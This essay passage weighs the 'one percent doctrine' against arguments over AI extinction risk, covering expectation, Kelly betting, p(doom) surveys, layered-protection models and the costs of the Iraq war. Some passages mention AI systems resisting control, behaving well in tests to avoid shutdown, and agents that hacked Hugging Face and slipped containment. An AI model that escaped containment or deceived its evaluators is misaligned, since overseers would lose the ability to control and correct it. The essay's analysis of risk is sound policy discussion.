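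This test treats the threat Cheney was discussing differently from the danger of AI. A single terrorist bomb would do terrible damage in one place, unless it set off a wider war, so it calls for weighing costs and benefits. Taleb and colleagues put nuclear energy in the same group because its possible harm is comparatively limited. AI could belong in the other group, because companies can copy software around the world in seconds and much of the economy runs on connected computers. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence could use those connections to kill everyone would therefore have grounds to apply the rule about ruin to AI.

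### Betting everything

In a 2023 blog post, *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, the writer Scott Alexander used gambling to explain why AI might be different from other technologies. He agreed that people have often been too cautious about new technology, and that inventing things is a very good bet overall. But a sensible gambler never stakes everything on a single bet, however good the odds, and he thought that building a technology that could destroy the world would be such a bet.

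The idea comes from the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to bet. Suppose that a gambler starts with $1,000 and can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time. She doubles her stake if it lands heads and loses it if it lands tails. For a bet like this, the formula is

f = 2q − 1

where q is the chance of winning and f is the share of her money that she should bet. With q at 0.75, she should bet half of what she has each time.

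If she bets everything on each of ten flips, she has about a 94 percent chance of ending with nothing. Her average result is still about $57,700, because she has a small chance of winning all ten flips and ending with over a million dollars. If she bets half her money each time, her average result is only about $9,300, but she never goes broke and more often than not ends with at least $6,400. Most people would find the second strategy far more sensible, despite its lower average.

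The comparison explains well why a good record with earlier inventions might not justify a risk of extinction. A civilization can lose many bets on new medicines or fuels and still try again. It can't try again after losing a bet on superintelligence, and it also loses the benefits of everything it would have invented later.

As an argument against expected value, though, it is weaker than it looks, because the formula itself comes from an expected value calculation. It maximizes the expected *logarithm* of the gambler's money rather than the money itself, which counts each doubling of her wealth as equally good. The logarithm falls without limit as her money approaches zero, so the formula treats going broke as infinitely bad. Applied literally to human survival, it would forbid any technology with any chance of causing extinction. Alexander doesn't go that far. He accepts that every new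 technology carries some minute chance of destroying the world, so he too needs to know roughly how large the chance is.

It also matters whether AI is a single bet. A developer could say that companies build it one model at a time and can stop if the results are bad, as the gambler can look at each flip before deciding on the next. That would be a good answer if every dangerous system showed signs of danger while people could still shut it down. But if the first serious failure could cause extinction, building AI one model at a time doesn't make the stake smaller.

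A gambler can also leave the casino, but a company that stops doesn't end the risk, because a rival may still take it on everyone's behalf. Alexander's comparison therefore supports an agreement that covers all developers better than it supports one company's decision to stop.

### Losing a city and losing everyone

A nuclear explosion in a city might kill hundreds of thousands of people, and the loss would be permanent for them and their families. But the country would still exist, and its government could find out how the terrorists got the bomb, guard nuclear material better and prevent a second attack. After human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from what happened.

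This difference affects how long a government can wait for evidence. Officials who do too little about terrorism can correct the mistake after the first attack, although the harm will have been terrible. Extinction would leave no one to correct the mistake, so although officials may learn from smaller accidents, they can't wait for proof that only the disaster itself would provide. A rule of acting early on incomplete evidence is therefore easier to defend for AI than for the threat Cheney was discussing.

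Friedman's comparison with insurance also fails for extinction. Fire insurance is worth buying even though it doesn't make a fire less likely, because the owner will be alive to collect the money. Nobody could collect anything after an extinction, so a precaution is useless unless it makes extinction less likely. An advocate who calls a ban "insurance" still has to show that the ban would do that.

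The size of the loss matters too. If a bomb would kill 500,000 people, a 1 percent chance of an attack means 5,000 expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 1.6 million chance of extinction also means 5,000 expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Someone who thinks Cheney was right to take a 1 percent chance of a bomb seriously should therefore take a far smaller chance of extinction at least as seriously. But the comparison depends on multiplying each loss by its probability, so it gives no reason to treat a chance of 1 in 1.6 million, or 1 in 100, as a certainty.

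## How large the chance is, and whether evidence can change it

The figures people quote for the chance of extinction from AI come from forecasting tournaments, models and researchers who have spent years on the subject, whereas Cheney's one percent was nobody's estimate. But the AI figures range from well under 1 percent to almost 100 percent.

### What the percentages refer to

Estimates of p(doom) are hard to compare because people mean different things by doom. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some mean extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Many also don't say what period their estimate covers.

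In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that put the same question to AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting political and economic events. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The results below come from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 Normal Tech essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They are shown with some individual estimates, most of them from Axios.

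| Who | Date | Estimate | By when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (median) | Late 2022 | 3 percent | 2100 | Extinction |
| Superforecasters (median) | Late 2022 | 0.38 percent | 2100 | Extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10 percent | Within the next decade | AI kills all humans |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Quoted in 2026 | 10 to 20 percent | A few decades | Extinction |
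| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Quoted in 2026 | 10 to 25 percent | Not given | A catastrophic outcome |
| Elon Musk | Quoted in 2026 | Around 20 percent | Not given | "Doom", undefined |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Quoted in 2026 | 99.99 percent | Not given | "Doom", undefined |

The difference between the first two rows matters for policy. If the danger stayed the same every year, the experts' 3 percent would come to about 0.4 percent per decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to about 0.05 percent. In Charles Jones's model, which looks ten years ahead, spending on safety becomes worthwhile once the risk reaches about a third of a percent. So only the experts' figure would justify any spending. Both figures are almost four years old, and AI has improved so much since then that the same people might answer differently now.

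Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reports. That makes his own estimate a little more like Cheney's one percent than Sanders's speech suggested, although Hinton did mean it as an estimate.

### Four layers of protection

Some estimates come with their working. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with the ways in which humanity could survive. The three philosophers describe four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough:

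1. The science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
2. The science works, but humanity bans the research.
3. No ban holds, but the goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity.
4. Some systems have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They see a weakness in each layer. AI has improved quickly, and so much money and talent is going into it that researchers may never hit a barrier. Every country would have to agree to a ban, and each would gain by breaking it. Powerful AI systems might compete with people for resources and resist human control. Oversight depends on things that can fail, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and over thousands of years even small chances of failure add up.

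Disaster follows only if all four layers fail, so its probability is

p = (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c) × (1 − d)

where a, b, c and d are the chances that each layer works, assuming that the earlier ones have failed.

Someone might give the four layers chances of 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent of working. She then sees a 90 percent chance that science won't stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance that no ban holds leaves 72 percent. Half of that, 36 percent, is the chance that the systems also have dangerous goals. Oversight then has a 60 percent chance of failing, so she puts the chance of disaster at 21.6 percent.

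If she instead gave every layer the same chance of working, she would get these results (the paper includes the first, fourth and last rows):

| Chance that each layer works | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 70 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 60 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 6.25 percent |
| 40 percent | 13 percent |
| 10 percent | 66 percent |

A person who thinks each layer will probably work, at 60 percent, ends up with a fifth of the danger seen by a person who says 40 percent. Neither of them could easily show that the other was wrong. The pessimist in the last row thinks disaster is 6,561 times as likely as the optimist in the first row does. (The paper says that this is the difference between their chances of *survival*, but those are 34 and 99.99 percent, which differ by a factor of about three.)

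Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimist's figures unreasonable and think the danger is at least 5 percent. They point out that even if the first two layers together have an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, the last two must have at least a 75 percent chance to keep the danger below 5 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but many people would accept that 75 percent figure. To bring the danger below 1 percent on the same assumption, they would have to give the last two layers at least a 95 percent chance, which is much harder to defend.

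The 5 percent also covers a few thousand years, and it includes near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. Spread evenly over 2,000 years, a 5 percent chance is only about 1 in 3,900 per decade. The philosophers don't claim that the danger is constant, and most people who worry about AI expect it to come early. But an advocate can't use this paper's 5 percent as the chance of extinction in the next ten years.

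The result also depends on which layers are listed. If there were a fifth way to survive, with a 50 percent chance of working, the 6.25 percent in the table would fall to about 3 percent. But people who judge each layer separately may underestimate the danger, because the layers could easily fail together. For example, a race between countries that prevents a ban might also lead companies to neglect safety research and oversight.

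The second layer already counts the chance that humanity will adopt a ban, so anyone who wants to know what a ban would achieve has to start from the danger without one. With the other three layers at 50 percent each, that danger is 12.5 percent.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates multiplied the chances of a series of uncertain steps and got a best estimate of only about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He also argued that averages are misleading when the chance of each step could vary by orders of magnitude. Suppose, for example, that each of the four layers is equally likely to be weak, with a 90 percent chance of failing, or strong, with a 10 percent chance. The average chance of disaster is still 6.25 percent. But the chance is below 1 percent in 11 of the 16 possible combinations, and most of the average comes from the one combination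 in which every layer is weak.

So the expected size of the danger can be over 6 percent even if the danger is probably tiny. Someone who goes by expected value should use that expected size when deciding what to do now. She should also be willing to pay for research into which combination is real, because the answer might show that a ban is unnecessary.

### No reference class, no theory and no track record

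Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use any of these numbers. They argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

An estimate of a risk can be based on past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents involving similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. There is no good reference class for human extinction caused by AI. People have tried using the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, but neither is informative about whether anyone can build superintelligence or control it.

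She could instead rely on a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to calculate how often a huge one will strike. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics.

A forecaster could ask people to trust her judgement because of her track record. That works for elections, which happen often, but forecasting scores hardly penalize people who overestimate very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the first would score better. Someone who says 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record.

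They suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it. This might explain why the AI experts in the tournament gave higher figures than the superforecasters. Another possible explanation is that the experts knew more about AI.

Their worry about policy resembles the charge that advocates repeat Cheney's doctrine, although they compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager. With billions of lives at stake, they write, even a 1 percent risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, so it matters a great deal if the 1 percent is made up. They add that a government owes its citizens an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that an expert's hunch doesn't count as one. This is a good objection to any law whose only support is a number. But Cappelen and colleagues do offer an explanation,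 and a citizen can see which layer she disagrees about.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued that AI is best understood as a "normal technology". The blogger oliviahelens, who disagrees with them, writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal and to build resilience against catastrophes. They think drastic measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. In 2024 they wrote that little evidence could change anyone's beliefs about extinction, but their interest in reducing uncertainty suggests that evidence can be useful after all.

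### Declining to give a number

Several people have replied that those who avoid giving a number still make an estimate, only a vaguer one. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, writes that everyone makes claims about the future, and that a word like "negligible" is a forecast too. Scott Alexander had made a similar point in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He admits that probabilities about AI deserve less confidence than those about elections, but thinks a percentage is still the clearest way to state a weakly held opinion. He puts the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20 percent.

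Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities for unique events, but they object to governments relying on those probabilities. This narrower position is harder to answer, but a government that ignores all estimates still has to decide what to do. The $300 billion policy described earlier, which removes a tenth of the danger, breaks even if the chance of extinction is about 1 in 1,500. Officials who reject it only because extinction seems too unlikely are acting as if the chance were lower than that.

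As a defender of the essay could point out, officials might reject the policy for other reasons, such as doubting that it would remove a tenth of the danger. Their decisions therefore don't reveal exactly what probability they have in mind. But a government can't avoid taking a position on the probability by choosing only policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A government that follows this advice will never adopt a measure whose only benefit is to prevent extinction, just as if it thought the chance was zero.

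The essay at AI Snake Oil says that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, a reader, asked in a comment how anyone can be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk. He thought governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high. Another reader, Malcolm Sharpe, observed that estimates of p(doom) have no clear baseline. Companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want that, so it's hard to say what the danger would be if nobody tried to reduce it. Forecasters could help by stating which safety measures they assume.

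Using a range instead of a single figure would answer some of these objections, since a cheap safety measure may be worth having at both the low and the high end. Supporters of an expensive ban might still have to explain why they favour the higher figures.

### Those who think the chance is large

Some of the most committed opponents of superintelligence expect it to cause extinction, so their case doesn't rely on a small chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleague Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title as a prediction. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", has also rejected arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous stake.

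Cheney's doctrine concerns small chances, so the comparison doesn't fit people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think disaster is close to certain if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They may be wrong about AI, but they could still be reasoning correctly about probability. They also think disaster is close to certain only if superintelligence is built that way, which leaves room to avoid it. The *Los Angeles Times* column "Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?" (2026) interprets Yudkowsky's reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation as a sign that it isn't too late to change course.

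Being nearly certain of disaster requires at least as much evidence as giving it a small chance. Once somebody has built superintelligence, only the last two of the four layers remain. To be 95 percent sure of disaster at that stage, a person would have to give each of those two no more than about a 2.5 percent chance of working. Even the pessimist in Cappelen and colleagues' paper gives each one a 10 percent chance, which would make disaster 81 percent likely.

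Other people are nearly as confident in the opposite direction. Newport claims in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligent AI. For *AI could possibly end humanity*, Broad and Metz asked Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, about such dangers. He said "We are very far away" and added that he would worry much more about an escaped virus.

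A legislator who can't tell which experts are right may still arrive at a small chance of extinction. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and also expects companies to build superintelligence unless somebody stops them, her estimate of that chance is at least about 9 percent. She then has to decide how to act on it, and Cheney's rule is one option.

### Ten percent in four retellings

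Hubinger's estimate shows how one person's judgement can come to sound like established fact. On 8 September 2026, he replied to Coxon's resignation post, saying that AI could kill all humans and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* also quoted a follow-up in which he called the risk from current models "low" and said he was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself.

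The next day Maxwell (2026) left "more than" out of the headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, but kept the ten-year time limit in the article. The article's summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which isn't in Hubinger's sentence.

On 10 September Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote on Substack that Anthropic's "lead AI safety researcher just resigned" and had put the chance of extinction at 10 percent (Khanna, 2026). He had confused two people. Coxon had resigned, but he had worked on training models, not on safety. Hubinger, who leads alignment research, was still at the company, as Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* had made clear the day before. Khanna also left out the estimate's time limit. He went on to ask for a federal agency, safety certification before release,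 liability and insurance, criminal penalties, and hearings with protection for whistleblowers.

Six days later, a subheading in The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) attributed the estimate to the whole company, calling it "Anthropic's admission" of an extinction risk above 10 percent. International Business Times had reported that Anthropic declined to comment on the posts.

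The last version is a petition, Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which had 29,455 signatures by late October. It attributes the estimate to "insiders" in general. It also says that Anthropic researchers warned AI could kill everyone by 2030, which is closer to Coxon's "by the end of the decade" than to Hubinger's ten years. Readers could easily conclude that insiders see a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030. If Hubinger's 10 percent were spread evenly over his ten years, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 4 percent.

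Not every outlet made these mistakes, and some of the changes are small. Rounding "more than 10 percent" down to 10 understates the estimate. Changing who gave the estimate is more serious, because a figure from "insiders" sounds like a survey result. Suskind's retellings altered Cheney's remark in a similar way, from help with a weapon to possession of one. In both cases, people who hear only the later version can't tell how much evidence supported the original.

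Khanna's proposals might still be sensible, and the case for a licensing agency doesn't depend on an exact number. But someone advocating a ban that is worthwhile only if the chance is above 4.5 percent, as in the earlier example, would need to know what period the estimate covers.

### What could change someone's mind

Waiting to see whether extinction happens won't settle much about how likely it was. If it happens, nobody will be left to compare forecasts, and if it doesn't, survival will be only weak evidence for the lower forecasts. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. The first gives survival a 90 percent chance and the second gives it 99.99 percent, so surviving the ten years would favour the second forecast by a factor of only about 1.1.

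They could use events along the way instead. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10 percent. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The worried person had thought such an attack 80 percent likely, so she raises her estimate only to 10.2 percent. The sceptic had thought it 1 percent likely, and in Hickman's example he raises his estimate to one in a thousand.

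She is right that the sceptic should raise his estimate of extinction further, but her example raises it too far. An event he thought 1 percent likely can multiply his estimate by at most a hundred, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Someone who starts with a very low estimate can therefore remain a sceptic after one alarming event, although he shouldn't after several.

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the number of agents at 700. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable", but treats the hack as an indication of how a smarter AI might exploit human weaknesses.

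How much this incident should change a sceptic's estimate depends on how likely he thought such an incident was with and without an eventual extinction. Suppose he thinks it was four times as likely in a world where AI will eventually cause extinction as in a world where it won't. Then a chance of 0.1 percent should become about 0.4 percent, and a chance of 1 percent should become nearly 4 percent. If he had always expected poorly supervised software to break into other systems, he might think the incident was almost as likely in either world, and his estimate would hardly change.

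The hack is evidence about the last two of the four layers. The agents chose a harmful way to reach a goal in a test, and OpenAI's containment failed. Anyone who thought that companies could easily keep AI systems under control should be less sure now. But OpenAI could still shut the agents down, and Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged existing systems incapable of causing a loss of human control. Newport's doubts are about the first layer, and a successful hack by existing AI is much weaker evidence that anyone can build superintelligence.

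A danger is also hard to test when people describe it only vaguely. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Coxon admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", and the cybersecurity researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade dismissed the arguments as science fiction. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, most of the insiders who predict extinction know little about the fields in which they expect it to begin.

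Advocates don't have to predict every detail, just as a chess player can expect to lose to a champion without knowing which move will beat her. But they can name some of the steps. CityNews describes a RAND report which found that AI couldn't cause a nuclear war "at present" because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch. Anyone can watch for that change, which should worry both sceptics and advocates.

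Some experts have already changed their minds. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, "now sees" a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, but the evidence they had was mostly each other's arguments. If the tournament were held four years later, they would also have evidence from the behaviour of much more capable systems.

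Evidence should be able to lower an advocate's estimate too. Suppose she gives each of the three layers other than a ban a 50 percent chance of working, which makes the danger without a ban 12.5 percent. The ban she supports is worthwhile only if that danger is above 4.5 percent. If researchers learned to check the goals of systems more capable than themselves, and outside testers repeatedly failed to get dangerous systems past their safeguards, she might raise the last two layers to 75 percent each. The danger would then be about 3 percent, and she should stop supporting the ban. A long period in which AI stopped improving despite heavy investment could have a similar effect by raising the chance she gives the first layer.

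An advocate may reply that a dangerous AI could behave well during tests to avoid being shut down. That's a good reason not to treat good behaviour as proof of safety. But if bad behaviour in a test raises the estimated chance of disaster, good behaviour in the same test must lower it at least slightly. An advocate who counts both as signs of danger is reasoning as Rumsfeld did when he dismissed the lack of evidence about Iraq, and no test result could lower her estimate.

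## What happened when the doctrine was applied

Suskind claimed that the one percent doctrine guided American policy for years. If so, its results should show how well it works, but they are hard to judge because officials seldom said which rule they were following. The investigation of Umma Tameer-e-Nau is the easiest place to start, since Cheney was talking about that case when he stated the doctrine.

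### Two scientists from Pakistan

The investigation was under way about a month before the briefing at which Cheney spoke of one percent. Pakistan detained Mahmood and his colleague Chaudhri Abdul Majeed on 23 October 2001 at America's request, according to Albright and Higgins (2002) in *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists*. Tenet thought the first round of questioning was doomed. In a memoir passage that appears in Dawn's *Al Qaeda desperate to acquire N-bomb*, he complains that Pakistani interrogators treated UTN's board members "deferentially".

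After the Taliban lost Kabul in November, journalists and soldiers searched UTN's offices there. They found records of road building and flour mills, but also papers about anthrax, drawings that seemed to show how a balloon could spread it, and a dismantled rocket. The briefing and Tenet's trip to Pakistan followed. At the time, Dawn's *CIA seeks help to track down Osama*, citing *The New York Times*, gave a different reason for the trip, reporting that Tenet wanted help with an assault on a mountain base where bin Laden might be hiding. Tenet may well have raised both subjects.

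The two scientists reportedly admitted to long talks with al-Qaeda's leaders about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons after interrogators confronted them with the new evidence. Bin Laden had claimed to have radioactive material, and the scientists said they had told him it wouldn't make a nuclear bomb. On 20 December Bush froze the assets of UTN and three of its directors. Mahmood failed about six lie detector tests and blamed his health. In January 2002 Pakistan decided not to charge either man, reportedly because a trial might embarrass the country and reveal nuclear secrets. It kept them under something close to house arrest. Mahmood later said he had met bin Laden only to raise money for a technical college, according to Dawn's *N-scientist confesses to meeting Osama*.

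Albright and Higgins think the scientists probably gave al-Qaeda a "road map" to a nuclear weapon but not the means to build one, and call its nuclear programme in 2001 "rather primitive". The WMD Commission, which Bush later appointed to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, reached a similar view. According to its *Case Study* on al-Qaeda, government experts still had no credible information in May 2002 that the group had a nuclear weapon or the material for one.

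The CIA's analysts were right to think an al-Qaeda nuclear bomb unlikely. But the commission found that they had no hard data for this judgement, and that al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme was further along than they had thought. Officials who ignored al-Qaeda's weapons programmes altogether because a nuclear bomb was improbable could have missed the biological one, which was more advanced.

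This is a good argument for investigating a small chance, but expected value supports that too. Suppose a bomb would kill 500,000 people and each life is worth $13 million, as in the earlier examples. The loss would be $6.5 trillion, and a 1 percent chance of it would be an expected loss of $65 billion. Questioning two scientists, freezing some bank accounts and flying to Islamabad cost a tiny fraction of that, so these steps would have been sensible even if the chance had been far below 1 percent.

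The United States also did much less than it probably would have done if it had been certain that scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb. The CIA was concerned about two more Pakistani nuclear scientists, but Pakistan had sent them to Myanmar shortly after the September 11 attacks and declined to bring them back for questioning, and the United States left the matter there.

The invasion of Afghanistan probably did more than any of this to reduce the danger, because al-Qaeda lost the protection of a government. But the invasion began on 7 October, weeks before the briefing, in response to an attack that had already happened. The doctrine therefore can't have driven the decision to invade, although according to Suskind's website it "has driven everything", including that war.

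### The decision to invade Iraq

Iraq matters more to the doctrine's reputation. According to WBUR's *Behind Bush's War On Terror* (2006), Suskind argued that the doctrine guided the policies that led to the war. In public, however, the administration did not argue for war on the basis of a small chance. On 26 August 2002, Cheney told a veterans' convention that "there is no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction.

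In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had biological weapons and probably had chemical ones, and most of them thought it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Anyone who believed this already thought the threat was far more likely than 1 percent, so they didn't need the one percent doctrine to justify acting on it.

The doctrine could still have influenced officials' thinking about the next step, whether Iraq would give its weapons to terrorists. The historian Melvyn Leffler interviewed more than twenty of Bush's officials for his 2023 book *Confronting Saddam Hussein* and argues that fear drove them to war. None of Bush's advisers doubted that Iraq was hiding weapons. They did not expect Saddam himself to attack America soon, but they feared he might arm people who would.

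The probability of such an attack depends on several steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that an official was 90 percent sure Iraq had the weapons, saw a 5 percent chance that it would pass them to terrorists if it did, and gave terrorists who received them a 20 percent chance of carrying out an attack. The chance of a handover is then 4.5 percent, which calls for the full response under the doctrine, but the chance of an attack is 0.9 percent, which is too low to require it. An official following the doctrine could reach either decision by choosing which of these two probabilities to use.

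Leffler's emphasis on fear gives Suskind some support, but Leffler's account of the decision to go to war does not. He thinks people have greatly exaggerated Cheney's influence over Bush, and calls it an "urban legend". He also says Bush hesitated for more than a year and hoped that the threat of war would make Saddam give up his weapons. Someone who treated the danger as certain might also have tried threats first, but would have had less reason to hesitate.

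Other scholars doubt that fear explains so much. In *Roundtable Review 15-6* (Costigliola, Casler and colleagues, 2023), Richard Immerman worries that Leffler relies on people with an interest in how history remembers them. James Lebovic argues that the administration always wanted to remove Saddam, whatever weapons he had. Megan Stewart points out that Bush refused to give United Nations inspectors more time when they seemed to be making progress. Leffler answers that in the summer of 2002 Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, agreed that war would be unnecessary if Saddam disclosed and gave up his weapons.

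Frank Costigliola, who introduces the discussion, asks why officials who were so worried about the weapons showed little concern that Iraqi troops might use them against the invaders. He also asks why securing the weapons was such a low priority after the invasion. These questions are difficult for Suskind as well as for Leffler. If officials had treated the danger as certain, they should have been desperate to reach the weapons before any terrorist did.

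Scholars have suggested many other motives for invading Iraq, including oil, spreading democracy and showing American power. Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the main reason because it was the one "everyone could agree on". Suskind himself argues that the administration invaded partly to show its determination, according to Commonweal's review, and his book describes people pushing Bush towards Iraq even before September 11, according to Publishers Weekly's summary. These motives have little to do with a 1 percent chance. An official who wanted to make an example of Saddam had a reason to invade even if there was no chance of a terrorist attack with Iraqi weapons.

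The evidence that the doctrine caused the war is therefore weak. It's more plausible that a similar way of thinking made the war easier to accept for frightened officials and for those who already wanted it.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. It found no stocks of biological weapons and no substantial stocks of chemical ones, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq. Most intelligence agencies had thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the best explanation turned out to be that it wanted them for ordinary rockets. But the group suggested that Saddam was keeping open the option of restarting his programmes once sanctions ended, according to an article from the intelligence officers' association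 AFIO (2014). United Nations inspectors had reported before the invasion finding no evidence of stockpiles or a revived nuclear programme, the Arms Control Association notes.

The commission blamed poor intelligence work. Much of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from a source code-named "Curveball", who had made it up. Analysts had also come to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons, and they took contrary evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. They had some reason to be suspicious, because they had learned after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than almost anyone expected.

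The commission found no sign that political pressure had distorted the analysts' work. It told Bush that the analysts had reported what they believed and "were simply wrong". But the White House had asked it to investigate the intelligence agencies, not the officials who used their reports, so its findings can't settle whether those officials would have gone to war on much weaker evidence, as the doctrine would have allowed.

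### Counting the cost

The Costs of War project at Brown University estimated in 2023 that the wars in Iraq and Syria had cost the United States about $1.8 trillion since 2003, or about $2.9 trillion including veterans' care up to 2050. It estimated that direct violence had killed roughly 280,000 to 315,000 people in Iraq, and 550,000 to 580,000 in the two countries combined. Many more people may have died because the wars damaged hospitals, water supplies and the economy.

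The White House had expected a far smaller bill. In December 2002 its budget director, Mitch Daniels, suggested that a war in Iraq might cost $50 to $60 billion. At that price, someone who went by expected value might have supported an invasion on a 1 percent chance of the $6.5 trillion bomb. If the war removed all of that danger, it would be worth $65 billion, slightly more than it cost. (This leaves out everyone the war would kill.)

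The war cost $2.9 trillion, so it would have been worthwhile only if it had at least a 45 percent chance of preventing such a bomb. Valuing 300,000 deaths in Iraq at $13 million each adds another $3.9 trillion, which brings the total to slightly more than the harm from the bomb. On these rough figures, the war would have been a mistake even if a nuclear attack had been certain without it. An official who believed Daniels's estimate could therefore have made a terrible decision under either rule, although only the expected value rule required her to make an estimate.

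The doctrine's critics also point to spending at home. By 2009 American governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the September 11 attacks, according to Slate. John Mueller, the critic of threat inflation, and the engineer Mark Stewart asked whether the extra spending was worth it. Their method, later set out in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, uses the same four quantities as the expected value formula. Since nobody knows how likely attacks are, they calculated how many attacks the spending would have to prevent to justify its cost.

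The answer in Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, is 1,667 attacks a year of the kind that a car bomber attempted in Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day. Other calculations use different measures of harm:

| Kind of harm | What the spending would have to prevent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A car bomb like the one in Times Square | 1,667 attacks a year | Mueller and Stewart |
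| Attacks like those in London in 2005, which killed 52 people | More than 30 a year | Nieman Watchdog |
| Deaths from terrorism, at $15 million each | About 4,800 a year | Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) |

In 2016, the last year for which there is a figure, the federal government spent $72 billion on domestic counter-terrorism. The Cato Institute compares that spending with the roughly seven people a year whom Islamist terrorists had killed in the United States since September 11. Nieman Watchdog calculates that the spending would return 3 cents for every dollar if it prevented one London-sized attack a year.

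A defender of the doctrine could object that Cheney was worried about a nuclear bomb, not a car bomb. The London attacks did at most $5 billion of harm, so 30 of them would do about $150 billion. A nuclear attack that did $6.5 trillion of harm would match that on average if its chance were about 2.3 percent a year. Someone who put the chance at 1 percent a year would still find the spending excessive, but by a factor of two or three instead of thirty. This assumes that the money would be as useful against a nuclear bomb as against a bomb on a train. Much of it paid for measures such as airport screening, which would do little to stop a bomb in a shipping container.

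It's also unclear how much of this spending the doctrine caused. In a summary that appears in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Schneier, 2011), Mueller and Stewart accuse officials of neglecting probability and concentrating on worst cases. Frightened voters were demanding protection, so officials could have made those mistakes without hearing of Cheney's remark.

### Why Iraq and not Pakistan

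A critic at Consortium News argued in 2006 that one percent is such a low threshold that any threat the administration noticed would exceed it. The personal blog post *July 4 2010 thinking about one percent* (2010) concludes that "no one quite meant it", because treating every such threat as certain would have required America to mobilize as it did in the Second World War, and it cut taxes instead.

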